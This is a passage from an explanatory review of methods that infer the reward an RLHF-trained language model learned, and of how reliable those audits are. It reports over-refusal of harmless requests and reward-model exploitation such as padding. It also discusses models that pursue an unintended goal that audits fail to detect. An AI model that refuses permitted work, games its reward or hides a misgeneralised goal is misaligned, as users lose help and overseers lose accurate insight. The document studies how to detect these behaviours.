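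In a small demonstration, Joselowitz and colleagues used 500 short sentences, half of which ended in a toxic adjective. The inferred reward had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.90. Its rank correlation with the true reward (Kendall's tau) was 0.40, which means it ordered about 70% of pairs correctly, ignoring ties. In the larger experiments, on Jigsaw comments and RealToxicityPrompts, the inferred reward classified 84.2% of texts correctly for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one, although the abstract gives a maximum of 85%.

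These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The demonstration used non-toxic outputs from the model after RLHF and toxic outputs from the model before it, so the data were already sorted by toxicity. The method might have found a similar reward if both sets had come from the original model, in which case the reward would show nothing about RLHF. This control would be easy to run.

The inferred rewards also classified texts slightly better than the reward Joselowitz and colleagues had used for training. This is good for a toxicity filter, but it means the inferred rewards were not exact copies of the training reward, since an exact copy would have scored the same.

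### Rewards from the change between two models

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This gives an explicit formula for the reward. Let π₀(y | x) be the probability that the original model answers prompt x with reply y, and π_E(y | x) the same probability for the finished model. If training maximises the expected reward minus κ times the relative entropy between the two models, the best possible result is

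π_E(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/κ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

R(x, y) = κ log[π_E(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + f(x),

where f is any function of the prompt. This is close to the formula that Cao and colleagues proved for agents that keep some randomness. A whole reply counts as one action here, with no later rewards to redistribute, so the only remaining freedom is a constant for each prompt and the scale κ.

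The formula recovers only the change between the original model and the finished one. If the original model gave a polite reply half the time and a rude one half the time, and the finished model is polite 90% of the time, the formula gives the polite reply a reward κ log 9 ≈ 2.2κ higher than the rude one. But if the original model was already polite 90% of the time and RLHF left this unchanged, the formula gives both replies the same reward. It also returns a reward for any two models that can produce the same replies, even if the second learned by copying examples, without any reward. And it assumes that training reached its optimum, so a model that stopped in something like the corner stage would seem to have a reward for the corner.

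Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, estimate this reward without calculating the probability of any reply. For each prompt, they take one reply from the finished model and four from the original, and train a separate network to pick out the finished model's reply. The network gives reply i a probability of

exp(R_i) / Σ_j exp(R_j).

The unknown Z(x) and the original model's probabilities are the same in every term, so they cancel.

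They tested the method on Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, which they trained with five known reward models. With a 98-million-parameter reward network and 50,000 contrasts between replies, the rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89, although the introduction gives it as at least 0.89 in every case. The two rewards agreed on 84–88% of pairwise comparisons. With only 5,000 contrasts the correlation was 0.79, and going from 50,000 to 100,000 made almost no difference. A correlation across prompts partly depends on f(x), which the replies don't determine, so comparisons within a prompt are the fairer test.

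Beigi and colleagues then retrained the original model on the inferred reward. GPT-4 preferred the new model's replies to the finished model's in 46–49% of cases, where 50% would mean no overall preference. In one comparison, the average true reward was 2.15 for the original model, 4.55 for the finished model and 4.41 for the new one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the same contrasts without building a separate reward, did slightly better than the new model, at 4.52, so reproducing the behaviour does not require an explicit reward.

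An explicit reward has the advantage that researchers can examine its parts. Beigi and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They looked for features that were unusually active in a small set of replies known to exploit flaws in the reward model. They found 22 features linked to padding and repetition, and 19 linked to unnecessary refusals. Penalising such features and retraining cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose from 89.8% to 91.2%.

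This intervention is better evidence than a correlation because it predicts what happens when someone changes the reward. But the features belong to the reconstructed reward network, and the language model may not use them. Limiting the number of active features makes the explanation easier to read, but doesn't show that the model's own reasons are sparse. Beigi and colleagues also acknowledge that an auditor needs some idea of what the flaw looks like before collecting the examples.

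### What a narrow posterior means

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) use Bayesian IRL to infer a distribution over rewards, because a single inferred reward doesn't show how many others would fit the same behaviour. They used RLHF to train seven models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-8B, to avoid toxic text, with a toxicity classifier as the true reward. For each prompt, they paired a completion from the model before RLHF with one from the model after it. The inferred reward is θ·φ(o), where φ(o) is a fixed list of features taken from the model's representation of the text o, and θ is a list of unknown weights.

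Their prior gives each weight an independent Gaussian distribution centred on zero. The likelihood is a Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one text to another is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻) = 1/(1 + exp(−αθ·[φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)])).

Here o⁺ is always the completion from the model after RLHF, and the constant α sets how decisive the preferences are. The study split the pairs into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

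The final reward scored the completion from the model after RLHF above the other completion in 75% of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B and 77% for Llama-3.1-8B. On single texts, the chance that a random non-toxic text scored above a random toxic one was 0.83 for the smaller model and 0.92 for the larger. A repeat of the audit with a reward for helpfulness gave a pairwise result of about 73% for both models.

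Bou and colleagues measure the posterior's width by the log-determinant of its covariance matrix, which in their approximation is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. For Llama-3.2-1B, the log-determinant fell in every round and ended at −897. They take this as direct evidence that the reward had become less ambiguous, but there are several reasons to doubt that interpretation.

The log-determinant depends on the number of features. If φ has as many entries as the models' internal representations, that is 2,048 for the smaller model and 4,096 for the larger. The smaller model's log-determinant of −897 then corresponds to a typical standard deviation of about 0.80 per weight, and the larger model's −1,285 corresponds to about 0.85. So the typical weight is slightly less certain in the larger model, although the paper presents that model's lower log-determinant as a sign of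 a more identifiable reward.

A more serious problem arises when features occur together. Suppose that in every pair, the text with more insults also has more swear words, by exactly the same amount. The data can then determine the sum of the two weights but not the difference between them. The log-determinant will still fall indefinitely, because the sum becomes more and more certain, so it can't be used to detect that the difference is as uncertain as it was at the start.

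The approximation that Bou and colleagues use treats the weights as independent, so it hides this uncertainty even from someone who looks for it. Suppose both weights have a prior variance of 1, and the data add 100 to the precision of each weight but constrain only their sum. An exact calculation gives the difference between the weights a variance of 2, as in the prior. The approximation gives each weight a variance of 1/101 and the difference a variance of about 0.02. An auditor would conclude that she knew how strongly the model penalises swear words on their own, when the Gaussian prior had divided the penalty equally between insults and swear words. The mistake would matter when the model had to continue a friendly text containing a swear word.

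Bou and colleagues also compare the five rounds with a single round, after which the log-determinant was only −196. Exact Bayesian inference gives the same posterior however the same data are split into rounds, so the difference must come from additional pairs or from the approximation and how they fitted it. Accuracy on pairs was 76.0% after the single round and 75.2% after all five, so the narrower posterior was no better at recognising the finished model's completions.

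In their check for unfamiliar text, the uncertainty of the inferred reward was almost perfectly correlated with a text's distance from the training texts (0.989). Much of this follows from the prior. Before any data arrive, the variance of θ·φ(o) is the prior variance times the squared length of φ(o). Because they standardised the features on the training texts, that length already measures how unusual a text is. An auditor can use the variance to spot unusual inputs, but a high correlation doesn't show that the inferred reward is correct.

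The policy-level test is the most informative part of the audit, because training a new model on a reward favours texts that score highly and so can expose errors that rarely affect a fixed set of pairs. Bou and colleagues trained the original model on the average inferred reward from each round. With the first round's reward, the model avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it wrote coherent text, and its toxicity on held-out prompts fell about as much as under the true classifier. The later rewards are therefore safer to optimise in this setting, however the log-determinant is interpreted.

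### Agreement with the training reward is not the model's goal

The audits use three kinds of check.

| Audit | Agreement with the training reward or toxicity labels | Recognising the finished model's text | Training a new model on the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | 84–89% of texts classified correctly | no separate figure | toxicity scores similar or better |
| Beigi and colleagues | rank correlation of 0.81–0.89 | used to fit the reward | preferred in 46–49% of comparisons |
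| Bou and colleagues | 0.83–0.92 for ranking toxic and non-toxic texts | 75–77% of pairs | toxicity falls about as much as with the true reward |

A reward could pass all of these checks even if the model doesn't pursue it. For the mouse trained with α = 0, an audit that returned "reach the cheese" would agree perfectly with the training reward and predict every move in the training situations, and a new network trained on that reward would behave like the original. But the audit would be wrong about where this mouse goes when the cheese moves. An audit that returned "reach the corner" would predict that correctly, but it would score lower for disagreeing with the training reward if the test included other cheese positions.

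A language model trained against a toxicity classifier might have learned to avoid certain words, or to avoid hurting people. On most prompts the two goals lead to similar text. An auditor could distinguish them with prompts where they conflict, such as a request for a cruel message in polite language or for a history essay that quotes a slur. She would judge each candidate reward by how well it fits what the model writes, rather than by how well it matches the classifier's scores.

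Researchers could test the audits themselves in a similar way. They could train models in situations where two goals call for the same behaviour, then keep the models that follow the unintended goal when the two conflict. The auditor would see only outputs from situations where the goals agree, but could choose new situations to test. A good auditor would choose situations where the goals conflict and identify the corner as the model's goal, although no test of behaviour could distinguish between rewards that predict the same behaviour everywhere.
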